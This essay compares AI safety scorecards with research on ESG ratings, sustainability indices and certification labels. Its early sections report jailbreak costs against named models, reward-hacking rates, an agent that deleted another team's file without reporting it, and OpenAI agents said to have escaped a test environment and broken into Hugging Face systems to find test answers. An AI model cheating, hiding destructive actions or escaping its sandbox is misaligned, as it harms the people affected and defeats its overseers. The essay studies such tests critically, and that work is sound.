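The AI Safety Index combines assessments of a company's policies, its disclosures and its models' behavior, which other scorecards mostly keep separate. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates policies by examining how companies' published safety frameworks identify risks, set thresholds, reduce the risks and assign responsibility. It last updated its ratings in July 2026. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates disclosure. A company could do well on SaferAI's ratings while ignoring its own framework, or on Stanford's index by being open about a dangerous product.

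Several newer scorecards rate model behavior, which is harder to fake. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched one in July 2026 to measure how well models resist people who want help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that FAR.AI's researchers built a toolkit combining known ways around a model's safeguards. They then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a trick that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

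Finding a jailbreak that worked in every area cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and finding one just for cyberattacks cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their toolkit would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and an expert could find many more weaknesses in some of the models.

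FAR.AI has taken unusual care not to give the winners too much credit. It lists models from least to most secure, and says that withstanding its attacks is "not a certificate of safety", since it tried only some of the existing attacks. Falling short of its minimum standard is more informative than meeting it, because every defense in the standard is already in use by some developer.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a different kind of safety index on December 1. It scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones about similar subjects, because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. The index covers only harms that nearly everybody condemns, so it leaves out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right answer. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, but tests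 downloadable ones without any added safety filters, on the theory that a determined attacker wouldn't install them. This is a sensible way to study attackers, but the results are less useful to a business that would install the filters.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* the same day. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, some for misuse and others for how AI agents behave while working for ordinary users. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to appear successful without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system but deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

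InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of any model. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's two best performers, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to the same article, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI may have improved its models a great deal since then. The 25 artificial scenarios may also fail to capture what agents do when they have more freedom.

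These results only partly match the AI Safety Index. Google DeepMind came third in the Index, well ahead of xAI, but FAR.AI could break both companies' models with few resources, and a Google model did worse than Grok on reward hacking. Models from the same company can also differ enormously. Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model, cheated in only 8 percent of runs. So a buyer who chose a model by its maker's grade could easily end up with a bad one. Investors face a similar problem when ESG raters give very different assessments of the same firm. However, Anthropic and OpenAI do well on most of these scorecards, which is some evidence that their lead over their rivals is real.

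Polite, honest behavior from a model doesn't show that its maker is a good company or would hold back the next model. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had topped the safety rankings on the center's dashboard. A year later, the center published a statement that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. Both judgments could be right, because the dashboard tested how a model responded, while the statement was about a company racing to build self-improving AI.

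Another, older problem with tests of model behavior is that many safety scores rose with general capability, as Ren and colleagues described in *Safetywashing* in 2024. In the newsletter's counterexample, Gemini 3 Pro led nearly all the capability tests but trailed on safety. Artificial Analysis now plots its safety scores against its measure of intelligence, so readers can see how closely the two are related. The AI Safety Index uses several benchmarks in its current-harms domain, but its main results include no similar comparison.

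The scorecards are also less independent of one another than they seem. The institute took its safety-framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, though its own reviewers did the grading. Its current-harms domain includes results from the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. It also relied on Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch for a record of companies' safety research, which it had to update because he had last updated the site in September 2025. If all of these put Anthropic near the top, their rankings are not fully independent opinions.

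### What the headlines say

In July 2026, at least two prominent headlines about the Index fit under "no company does well" rather than "Anthropic first". Axios led with companies retreating from their safety pledges, although it gave Anthropic's rank and grade in the text. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which came from the national program *Here & Now*, had the same emphasis. The Index would be very good publicity for Anthropic if journalists mainly reported who ranked first.

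This is more striking because the institute's own list of key findings begins with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staying on top. The institute had tried to convey both messages in its press release for the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), whose full title adds that the top performers were widening their lead. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* singled out the worst company instead, and noted below the headline that none of the eight companies had scored well on existential risk.

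Coverage of Gray Swan's tracker was much more favorable to the leading companies. Faisal's headline praised OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating less than their rivals. The headline of Cawley's (2026) *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* also praised them, describing their newest models as far less likely to cheat. Whitehead's (2026) *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* emphasized the gaps and the poor results of downloadable models.

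A few headlines can't establish a pattern, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Most American readers know that a C+ is a mediocre grade. Few people know how often an AI agent ought to cheat, so a reporter can make sense of 0.8 percent only by comparing it with 62.8 percent. That comparison makes 4.1 percent look excellent too, though an agent with that rate would cheat on about 41,000 of every million tasks. Letter grades may therefore keep readers from giving the leader too much credit, as long as reporters include the grade with the rank.

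Companies can also quote the results themselves. Anthropic could truthfully advertise that independent experts had ranked it first of nine companies for safety, but a customer who saw only the advertisement wouldn't know that the experts had also called Anthropic's plans inadequate. OpenAI could put Gray Swan's chart in a sales presentation, since Gray Swan licenses its charts for anyone to reuse and offers them in press kits with its logo.

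### Who pays for the rankings, and who helps with them

In its latest survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their financial and other ties to the outsiders who test their models. Its reviewers thought that payment from OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this testing less independent. The same question about ties is worth asking of the organizations that rank the companies.

The institute received a very large cryptocurrency donation in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. It also has old connections to companies it grades. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 and later founded xAI, which nevertheless received an F. Jaan Tallinn, the early investor in Anthropic who also helps fund MATS, was one of the institute's founders. His connection is more awkward because Anthropic ranked first, but the institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest,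 and they gave Anthropic many bad grades and even harsher comments. Scorecards from other organizations also place Anthropic's models near the top. Favoritism is therefore an unlikely explanation for its rank, though the institute should print the connection beside the grades.

Gray Swan has a closer tie to the developer of a top-scoring model. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model now has the best score on Gray Swan's reward-hacking test. Gray Swan publishes its methods and an independence policy, but it keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Keeping the questions private is good practice, but it also means that outsiders have to trust Gray Swan more.

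Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of AI risks developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from more than twenty other organizations, including Gray Swan. Industry partners helped identify the harms the index covers first, and some of them, including NVIDIA, make models themselves. Nobody is likely to object to testing whether models help with weapons or child abuse, so the partners' influence would matter more in later versions, which Artificial Analysis intends to extend to subjects where companies have more to lose, such as manipulation and data privacy.

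FAR.AI, too, works with the kind of companies it ranks. It has tested models before and after release to help developers improve their safeguards, and it leads a group that is building tests for the European Union's AI Office. This work gives its researchers knowledge they could hardly get otherwise. It may also make them reluctant to offend a company that could refuse to work with them again, but FAR.AI did publish that Grok's safeguards cost $24 to defeat, which doesn't suggest much reluctance.

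Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews films, apps and other technology for families, has both rated OpenAI's products and worked with the company. In 2024, the two announced a partnership to produce guidance on AI for parents, teachers and teenagers. A parent may well see the nonprofit's name beside OpenAI's in that guidance without looking up its rating of ChatGPT. The partnership could then improve OpenAI's reputation even if the rating is honest.

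## What sustainability indices and certification labels do for a firm's reputation

It is hard to find out whether parents think better of OpenAI because of its partnership with Common Sense Media. There is better evidence from other industries, where outside organizations have rated investment funds, listed sustainable companies and labeled coffee for years, and researchers have seen how people then spent or invested their money. These choices are only a rough measure of reputation, because someone can think better of a firm without buying its products or shares, but using them avoids relying on what people tell pollsters.

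### Globes on mutual funds

On March 1, 2016, the research firm Morningstar started rating the sustainability of more than 20,000 mutual funds. Each fund got between one and five globes, based on the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of the companies it invested in. In each category of fund, the best 10 percent got five globes and the worst 10 percent got one.

In *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, Hartzmark and Sussman (2018) treated the launch of Morningstar's sustainability ratings, which give funds one to five globes, as a natural experiment. A determined investor could already have looked up a fund's holdings and the companies' scores, so any reaction had to come from the globes and the publicity around them. In the nine months before the launch, future five-globe and one-globe funds attracted money at similar rates. Over the next 11 months, the five-globe funds gained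 about 4 percent of their size relative to the general trend, and the one-globe funds lost about 6 percent. Hartzmark and Sussman estimate that the ratings caused investors to put $24 billion to $32 billion into five-globe funds and withdraw $12 billion to $15 billion from one-globe funds.

Funds with two, three and four globes all attracted money at about the same rate. Morningstar printed each fund's exact percentile in smaller type next to the globes, but investors mostly ignored it. In June 2016, 26 of the 265 funds in the emerging-markets category had five globes. The 26th and 27th funds were probably almost identical. Yet across all categories, funds that just missed five globes attracted less money each month than funds that just earned them, a difference of about 0.6 percent of a fund's size.

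Many investors must have guessed what Morningstar's globe ratings measured. When Hartzmark and Sussman asked 482 people what "sustainability" covers in a company's practices, 79 percent included the environment. No other topic reached 50 percent, although the ratings also covered social issues and governance.

In a separate experiment, 269 MBA students and 576 online participants assessed three funds to which the researchers had randomly assigned one, three or five globes. Both groups expected the five-globe fund to earn more and be less risky. The real funds' returns over those 11 months did not support this belief, and the one-globe funds may even have done better. The halo effect seen with cookies and chocolate therefore also applies to investments, even among students at a leading business school.

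Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2023), in *Sustainability or Performance?*, found that in less than a year, gaining or losing globes in Morningstar's sustainability ratings no longer affected how much money a fund attracted. Some managers had bought highly rated shares to gain globes, and those purchases performed badly. Investors kept responding to Morningstar's older star ratings, which rank funds by past returns. Gantchev and colleagues conclude that most investors had wanted good returns and had mistaken the globes for a sign of them, though some small investors may have stopped paying attention.

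Hartzmark and Sussman give more weight to people's values. In their experiment, MBA students could split $1,000 between each fund and a savings account, and they put $108 more into the five-globe fund than into the one-globe fund. The students' expectations about risk and return accounted for $60 of that difference. The other $48 may show that they would pay something to invest responsibly, but people who do this once in an experiment may not do it for years with their own savings.

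### Ratings of individual companies

*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (2023) followed 3,665 listed US firms through 4,679 changes in their MSCI ratings between 2013 and 2020. MSCI is one of the most influential raters, and its seven grades run from AAA down to CCC, much like credit ratings.

US funds with an explicit ESG objective followed these grades closely. They owned 13.1 percent less of a firm two years after a downgrade than just before it, and 17.1 percent more two years after an upgrade. Adding four other major ratings did not explain the funds' holdings any better. In the year after a downgrade, a firm's shares returned 2.37 percent less than expected, and the shortfall reached 3.78 percent after 19 months. Upgrades had a weaker and slower positive effect on returns.

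Fund managers took up to two years to sell a firm's shares after its ESG rating was downgraded. They would have sold within days if they had treated the downgrade as news about the firm, so *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* concludes that they mostly used the ratings to comply with their funds' mandates. A rating can therefore affect investment in a firm without improving anyone's opinion of it, as long as someone's investment rules refer to the rating.

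The ESG funds in the study seem too small to have moved prices much on their own. They owned about 0.03 percent of a typical firm, or $3 million of a firm worth $10 billion. Cutting that stake by 13.1 percent would mean selling about $400,000 of shares, while a 2.37 percent fall in the share price would lower the firm's value by $237 million. Other investors may follow MSCI's ratings without calling themselves ESG funds. Or MSCI may tend to downgrade firms whose shares were going to do badly anyway, in which case the downgrade would not have caused the fall. The study's method assumes that, without the downgrade, these firms' shares would have kept pace with those of firms whose ratings did not change.

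Studying changes in a rater's formula avoids this problem, because they alter a firm's rating when the firm has done nothing. Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022), in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance*, studied such a change at Sustainalytics, whose scores Morningstar used for its globes. A fairly large change in a firm's rating (one standard deviation) temporarily moved its share price by about 1 percent a month. They attribute this mainly to small investors' "blind reliance" on ratings, and found no similar reaction among mutual funds.

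*Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?* found that ESG funds were more likely to add a firm to their holdings after its rating rose for purely mechanical reasons. Funds that already held the firm did not buy more of it. ESG funds may respond differently from most mutual funds because they have mandates to satisfy, while most mutual funds do not.

Firms that received extra money under a new formula had done nothing to cause the gain. The money was not necessarily unearned credit, though, because the new formula may have been more accurate than the old one.

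### Joining and leaving the Dow Jones Sustainability Index

A sustainability index is a list of firms chosen partly on ESG criteria, so it resembles a job board's list of employers more than a set of grades. Each year, the Dow Jones Sustainability Index invited 2,500 large firms to fill out a survey and admitted the top 10 percent in each industry (Hawn, Chatterji and Mitchell, *How Firm Performance Moderates the Effect of Changes in Status*, 2014). Joshi, Pandey and Ross (2017), in *Asymmetry in Stock Market Reactions to Changes in Membership*, liken this to a tournament because a firm has to beat its direct competitors to get in.

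Researchers have mostly measured the value of membership with event studies, which compare a firm's share price around an announcement with the price expected from the wider market's movements. In early results from North America, joining the index seemed to bring a sustained rise in the share price, while removal caused a drop that disappeared within about 20 trading days. In their 2014 paper, Hawn and her coauthors also found that financially weak firms gained more from joining than strong firms did, and lost more from being dropped.

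The same three researchers then ran a much larger study, *Do investors actually value sustainability?* (Hawn, Chatterji and Mitchell, 2018), which compared firms from 27 countries over 17 years with similar firms outside the index. This time, most investor reactions were small or statistically insignificant, and the researchers concluded that investors "care little" about the announcements. Some evidence suggested that investors had come to value firms that stayed on the index, and that reactions to US firms had weakened.

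The larger study is more convincing. Earlier ones typically covered a few years and one region, and did not check what happened to comparable firms left out of the index. Without that check, researchers can credit the index when a group of firms just happens to do well in the week of the announcement. Hawn and colleagues are also wary of the best-known summary of the wider field, in which Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh pooled 251 studies from 35 years and found that social responsibility explained about 2.2 percent of the variation in firms' financial performance. Only 37 percent of the effects they pooled came from tests of whether the good conduct or the good results came first.

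A replication, *Do Investors Actually Value Sustainability Indices?*, also found that changes in index membership had no effect on share prices, and none on trading volume. But more financial analysts followed a firm after it joined an index, and long-term investors held more of its shares if it stayed. The replication compared firms with equivalent records of social responsibility, so it attributes these changes to the visibility that membership brings. An endorsement can apparently draw professionals' attention to a company without changing its share price.

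The globes moved tens of billions of dollars, while index membership barely moved share prices, because the globes were easier to notice and understand and also showed which funds were worst. Morningstar put a large picture on the web page where people were already comparing funds, and anyone could see that five globes were better than one. Investors had to seek out the news that a company had joined the index and know what that meant, and an index doesn't show how bad the firms outside it are.

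The two kinds of study also measure different things. Money going into a fund shows directly that some people want it more. But a company's share price may hardly move when some investors come to like the company more, because others are willing to sell to them. So the index studies are good evidence that membership did little for a firm's market value, but weaker evidence that it did nothing for the firm's reputation.

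### Races between early carmakers

The firms in these indices were mostly large and established. Early carmakers were more like AI companies, because they sold a new machine that many people thought dangerous and that no specialized agency rated. Rao (1994), in *The Social Construction of Reputation*, studied the American car industry from 1895 to 1912, when manufacturers proved themselves in public contests of reliability and speed. Henry Ford later said that winning a race had been "the best kind of advertising" at that time. Rao found that firms with more wins tended to survive longer, and argued that winning gave them a reputation for competence.

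Goldfarb, Zavyalova and Pillai (2018) rebuilt the data in *Did victories in certification contests affect the survival of organizations* and found the same pattern. Maryland Smith Research's *Early Auto Racing And Firm Survival* (2018) gives some of the numbers. Among 1,176 carmakers, the median firm lasted two years, and 72 percent failed during the period. For those that raced, the median was 4.5 years, and 35 percent failed.

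But firms that came second or third, or just took part, also tended to survive longer than those that didn't enter. The data could not separate the value of winning from the value of taking part. Rice Business' *Winning Isn't Everything* advises modern firms that they are better off entering such contests, which goes further than the evidence supports. A company that could build a car fit to race could probably also build one that people wanted to buy. Goldfarb himself thinks several of the tests fit this "mundane explanation" better. The pattern held when the replication used some stand-ins for firm quality, but neither study measured reputation, and neither had a good measure of how well the cars ran or how capable the managers were.

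The gap between 4.5 years and two is also misleading because a firm that went bankrupt after six months had little time to enter a race. The firms that raced were therefore bound to include fewer very short-lived ones.

Rao expected victories to help start-ups more than firms that had moved into cars from another business, because buyers knew less about the start-ups. Neither he nor Goldfarb and colleagues found this difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that reputation explains the pattern.

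Still, just taking part might help a firm's reputation. If it does, an AI company could gain some respectability by answering the Future of Life Institute's survey and appearing in its Index, whatever grade it gets.

### Labels that shoppers see

Experiments with shoppers come much closer to showing cause. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, by Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, reports an experiment in which a US grocery chain sold coffee with a Fair Trade label at some times and a generic placebo label at others. The research ran in 26 stores for six months, according to Progressive Grocer's *Fair Trade on the Rise*, which drew on an announcement by the coffee's certifier. Sales of the two most popular coffees rose by almost 10 percent when they carried the real label. Because the comparison was with another label, the increase cannot have come just from having an eye-catching label on the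 bin.

Some of these customers cared more about price. When the researchers raised the price of the more expensive coffee by 8 percent, sales held steady, but when they raised the price of the cheaper one by 9 percent, sales fell by 30 percent. Buyers of the cheaper coffee may like the label, but they are not willing to pay much for it.

A much larger study used data from eBay's UK site, which gives a "top rated" badge to sellers who meet its service standards. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014) compared how the same seller's identical items sold at the same price with and without the badge, using 1.6 million sets of listings from nearly 23,000 sellers. The badge made a sale 7 percent more likely, even after they allowed for its effect on how prominently eBay displayed the item. For an item at the median price of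 £14, the badge was worth about 89 pence.

The study covers more than 8,000 product categories, so it shows where a badge matters most. The effect was about 50 percent larger in categories where badges were relatively rare than where they were common. It was almost twice as large in markets with many competing sellers as in those where a few dominated. It was 45 percent larger for sellers with relatively little customer feedback than for those with a lot. When more sellers in a category got badges, their competitors' sales fell, especially if those competitors already had badges.

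One important difference between the badge and a safety grade is that eBay knows much more about its sellers than any outside organization knows about Anthropic, because eBay runs the marketplace and sees every transaction.

### How far this carries over to AI companies

A safety mark probably influences large AI customers much less than the badge influenced eBay's shoppers, so the eBay result is a poor guide to what a mark would add to Anthropic's revenue, 7 percent of which would be about $1.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A shopper on eBay pays before seeing the goods, while a business can try several AI models on its own work before it signs a large contract. Large AI customers also have plenty of other information. Elfenbein and colleagues mention research by Xiao, who found that certification had little effect on demand for childcare when providers already gave parents other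 information about quality.

A bank cannot find out by testing a model whether Anthropic would delay a dangerous release, though, and it may have little commercial reason to ask. The people who care most about this are prospective safety researchers, lawmakers and worried members of the public. A mark may therefore influence them most, but none of these studies of funds, indices, cars or shopping measured how such people respond to one.

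The small number of frontier AI companies also suggests a weaker effect, since the eBay badge had the least effect where a few sellers dominated. The effect also depends on how many rivals share the endorsement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all appear on the 80,000 Hours job board, so a listing there can hardly help one of them against the other two, though it might help all three against xAI and Meta. Only one company can come first in the AI Safety Index, so if endorsements shift any business or recruits between the leading companies, rankings should shift more than job boards do.

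Evidence from share prices is harder to apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which spent years as private companies without a public share price that could react to a listing or a grade. Private investors can also question a company before investing. Funds with ESG mandates can now consider buying Anthropic's shares, and the MSCI results suggest that an MSCI rating would matter far more to those funds than a grade from the Future of Life Institute. Even so, if they bought the usual 0.03 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, they would own about $300 million in shares. Events such as 80,000 Hours narrowing its OpenAI listings are very unlikely to affect what investors will pay, given how little investors reacted when a much better-known index dropped a firm.

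Investors reacted to ratings of five globes and one globe, but ignored the middle ratings and the exact percentiles. This response to simple, extreme marks should carry over well to AI safety rankings, because it concerns how people read ratings and not what they are buying. A C+ alone might therefore do little for Anthropic, but ranking first of nine is equivalent to five globes. The Fs that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received are equivalent to one globe, and they may hurt at least as much as first place helps, since one-globe funds lost a larger share of their money than five-globe funds gained.

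A safety mark may also have a halo effect on the product. Business students expected sustainable funds to be more profitable, so some customers will probably expect a company with a good safety grade to have more accurate models. If they are wrong, they should find out fairly soon by using the models, much as disappointing returns seem to have reduced investors' demand for funds with high globe ratings. Price may also matter, as it did for the cheaper coffee. But customers can use a model every day for years without learning what its maker would do if caution became very expensive, so a mistaken belief about that could last much longer.

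## Why ratings and labels can reward the wrong firms

A firm that attracts customers or investors with a good rating may deserve them, depending on how accurate the rating is. Researchers have tested accuracy far more often for ESG ratings and certification labels than for anything related to AI safety.

### What the Volkswagen scandal can't tell us

In September 2015, the Dow Jones Sustainability Index named Volkswagen the leader of its industry group. Later that month, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and kept pollution down only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

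The index relied heavily on a questionnaire that companies filled out themselves, which is unlikely to catch a company that is hiding a fraud. But Volkswagen also fooled regulators who had their own laboratories for years, so it would be harsh to call the index unusually careless.

We also learn very little from one case about how often the index was wrong. It invited 2,500 firms a year and admitted roughly 250. Suppose that 1 percent of the admitted firms and 2 percent of the others commit a serious fraud each year (both figures are invented). The index would then be fairly useful, because its members would be half as likely to commit fraud as the other firms, but it would still have two or three embarrassing scandals a year. Nobody would blame it for the 45 frauds at the other firms, and newspapers would not report that its remaining members had been honest. A useless index would have scandals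 too, so we have to compare misconduct among members with misconduct among similar firms outside the index.

Similarly, a scandal at Anthropic would not by itself show that the AI Safety Index had ranked it wrongly. AI companies could prepare their models for a particular test, much as Volkswagen prepared its cars for emissions tests.

### Raters who disagree about the same firm

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the scores that six prominent ESG raters gave the same 924 firms in 2014. The average correlation between two raters was 0.54, where 1 would mean that their scores rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from different agencies, by comparison, have a correlation of about 0.99. One ESG rater could place a firm in its top tenth while another rated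 it below average.

Credit raters have an easier job than sustainability raters, because they are all trying to predict whether a borrower will default, and they eventually find out. No similar event settles which rater was right about a firm's sustainability.

Berg and his coauthors sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labor practices, and set aside those that only one rater used. They then measured three sources of disagreement. Raters may differ in *scope*, as when one considers lobbying and another ignores it. They may differ in *measurement*, as when one judges labor practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from workers. Or they may give the same categories different *weights*. Measurement accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement, scope for 38 percent and weights for only 6 percent. Under a second method, scope mattered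 about as much as measurement, and weights still mattered little.

It is understandable that raters measure something as vague as labor practices differently, but they also disagreed about facts that anyone could look up. Their scores for whether a firm's chair and chief executive were different people had a correlation of just 0.59. On lobbying, two raters' scores were negatively correlated, so firms that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

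Some of these differences cancel out when a rater combines many categories. The average correlation between raters was 0.36 for water but 0.53 for the environment as a whole. If two raters were measuring the same quality and their errors were unrelated, a correlation of 0.54 between them would imply that each had a correlation of about 0.73 with the truth (the square root of 0.54), which would be quite useful. But raters who read the same company reports may make the same mistakes, so they could agree and both be wrong. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) do find some useful information in noisy ESG scores, especially in the relationship between the scores and stock returns, but a score that helps predict returns may not be a good guide to conduct.

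Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect among professional raters. A rater who gave a firm a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in others, and this accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that agencies assign analysts to firms instead of topics, so an analyst who likes a firm may score it generously in every category. Another is that some raters won't give a good score on any question a firm leaves blank, whatever the firm actually does, so a firm that fills out every questionnaire would look better across categories.

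AI safety rankings are probably at least as prone to measurement error, because experts disagree about what a safe AI company would do. The AI Safety Index has reviewers grade only the domains they know, which should limit the halo effect. But if a reviewer grades several domains, their impression of a company in one can still affect their grades in the others.

### Bad marks that predict better than good ones

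KLD, one of the oldest ESG raters, recorded firms' "strengths" and "concerns" separately. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) tested how well each reflected firms' environmental performance. The concerns summarized past performance fairly well, and firms with more of them later polluted slightly more and broke slightly more environmental rules. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations. The paper also found that KLD was not making the best use of publicly available data.

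The difference probably arises because concerns often record past events, such as fines, while strengths may record programs or policies that could achieve a lot or nothing. Most academic studies that use KLD's data nevertheless subtract a firm's total concerns from its total strengths. A firm with five of each gets a zero, the same as a firm with none of either, even though the five concerns are a reason to expect more pollution.

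This is a problem for job boards, which publish almost nothing but companies' strengths. A long list of safety vacancies shows that a company intends to hire safety staff, but it may also mean that previous staff quit. The failing grades in the AI Safety Index may be more reliable than the good ones, although nobody has tested this.

### Disclosure mistaken for conduct

If raters give firms credit for policies and reports, investors who follow the ratings may end up holding the firms that publish the most of them. *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) compared the holdings of 147 self-described ESG funds in the US with those of 2,428 ordinary funds run by the same managers in the same years, between 2010 and 2018. It used government records of fines and other penalties, along with data on carbon emissions, instead of relying on ESG scores.

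Firms that had broken labor laws in a given year made up about 37 percent of the average fund's holdings, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher in ESG funds. These violations included unsafe workplaces and unpaid wages. Firms in ESG funds were about as likely as others to break environmental laws but paid more in fines. The share of firms that violated consumer protection laws was 2.3 points lower in ESG funds.

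The ESG funds were also more likely to hold firms that voluntarily disclosed their carbon emissions. But these firms emitted no less from their own operations than the firms in ordinary funds, and had higher emissions from the energy they bought and from their suppliers and customers.

ESG scores help explain this. The ESG funds held firms with higher scores, but a firm's score rose with the amount it disclosed and had no clear relationship with its violations or its carbon emissions per dollar of revenue. A firm could improve its score by publishing its emissions, even if they were high.

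The difference in labor violations is modest, and some of it may be due to size. A company with hundreds of workplaces is more likely to be fined at one of them than a company with three, and large companies also tend to disclose more. Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest ESG funds and found that 22 described choosing or avoiding stocks on ESG grounds without mentioning financial consequences. That weakens the objection that these funds only promise to avoid firms whose environmental or social problems threaten their profits. The evidence shows that the firms ESG funds held had, on average, no better labor or environmental records than those in ordinary funds, which is probably not what their customers expected. It doesn't show that ESG funds seek out lawbreakers.

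In an earlier working paper, *Do the Socially Responsible Walk the Talk*, the same researchers found barely any correlation between firms' violations and their inclusion in two of the best-known social investment products, the KLD 400 Social fund and the FTSE4Good US Select index.

Some evidence is more favorable to ESG investors. *Perceived Corporate Values* (Pegoraro, Rizzo and Zambrana, 2024) found that money moves in and out of ESG funds in response to bad legal news about the firms they hold, and that ESG investors accept lower returns for less exposure to violations and lawsuits. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other results, because investors may sincerely want to avoid lawbreakers and still buy a fund that holds many of them. The paper tried to separate the investments that ESG investors make for moral reasons from those they make for profit, whereas Raghunandan and Rajgopal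 judged each fund's entire portfolio.

A label can do better if it measures the thing it certifies. Morningstar gives funds its Low Carbon label based on a carbon risk score calculated from their holdings. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that ESG funds with this label held firms with somewhat lower emissions per dollar of revenue, while funds that only described themselves as investing in environmentally friendly industries did not. The result is only marginally significant, and Morningstar introduced the label in 2018, at the end of the study period. Still, it suggests that the problem is what raters measure rather than the use of ratings.

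The AI Safety Index can reward the wrong firms because much of its evidence comes from what companies publish. FAR.AI and Gray Swan are less exposed to this problem because they test the models directly. Job boards may be the most exposed when their staff know little about a team beyond how the company describes it.

### Why a middling firm tells half the story

Firms can also choose what to disclose. The cruise company Royal Caribbean once pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress, but had installed it on only three of its 26 ships, all of which sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) takes this example from a report on greenwashing and uses the word for this kind of behavior, in which a firm truthfully discloses good news but withholds bad news to create too favorable an image.

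They also describe a US government program that let electric utilities report cuts in greenhouse gases one project at a time. Between 1995 and 2003, the utilities that took part reported reductions while their total emissions rose, and those that stayed out cut their emissions.

Lyon and Maxwell modeled which firms gain most from announcing successes while hiding failures. In their model, a firm has two activities, and each turns out to be good or bad for the environment. The manager may not yet know the results when he reports, and he can withhold a result but cannot lie about it. Investors know that a silent manager could be either uninformed or hiding bad news. Activists investigate firms that announce only one success and punish those they catch hiding a failure.

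In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a good result is worth 100 to the firm and a bad one nothing. The manager has a 50 percent chance of learning each result in time. Hiding a failure behind a success carries an expected penalty of 40. Three firms have each had one success and one failure, and all three managers know it. The firms differ only in reputation, meaning how likely investors thought each activity was to succeed. The table shows what each firm would be worth after each kind of report:

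| Reputation | Reports both results | Reports only the success | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (20% chance of success) | **100** | 80 | 22 |
| Middling (67%) | 100 | **110** | 100 |
| Excellent (90%) | 100 | 150 | **155** |

The firm with a poor reputation reports everything. Investors already expected it to fail, so it gains a lot by announcing the success and very little by hiding the failure. The firm with an excellent reputation reports nothing, because investors assume that both activities went well and an announcement would only attract the activists. The middling firm greenwashes by announcing its success and hiding its failure. The success is good news to investors, who still see a fair chance that the other activity also went well. They value that activity at 50 instead of 67 because the firm may be hiding something, but the firm still does better than if it had disclosed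 the failure.

A rater who only counted disclosures would rank these three firms in the reverse order of their reputations. This is a special case, because a firm with an excellent reputation will more often have two successes and announce both. But it helps explain why some studies have found that dirtier firms disclose more about the environment, while others have found that cleaner firms do.

Harsher punishment makes greenwashing rarer in the model, but it doesn't always make firms more open. It pushes firms with poor reputations toward full disclosure and those with good reputations toward silence. Lyon and Maxwell think something similar happened with the oil companies BP and Exxon. BP advertised its efforts against global warming, and activists gave it a mock award for greenwashing. Exxon loudly doubted climate science for years and got less attention from them. AI companies could likewise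 conclude from the campaign against Anthropic's safety branding that it is wiser to promise nothing.

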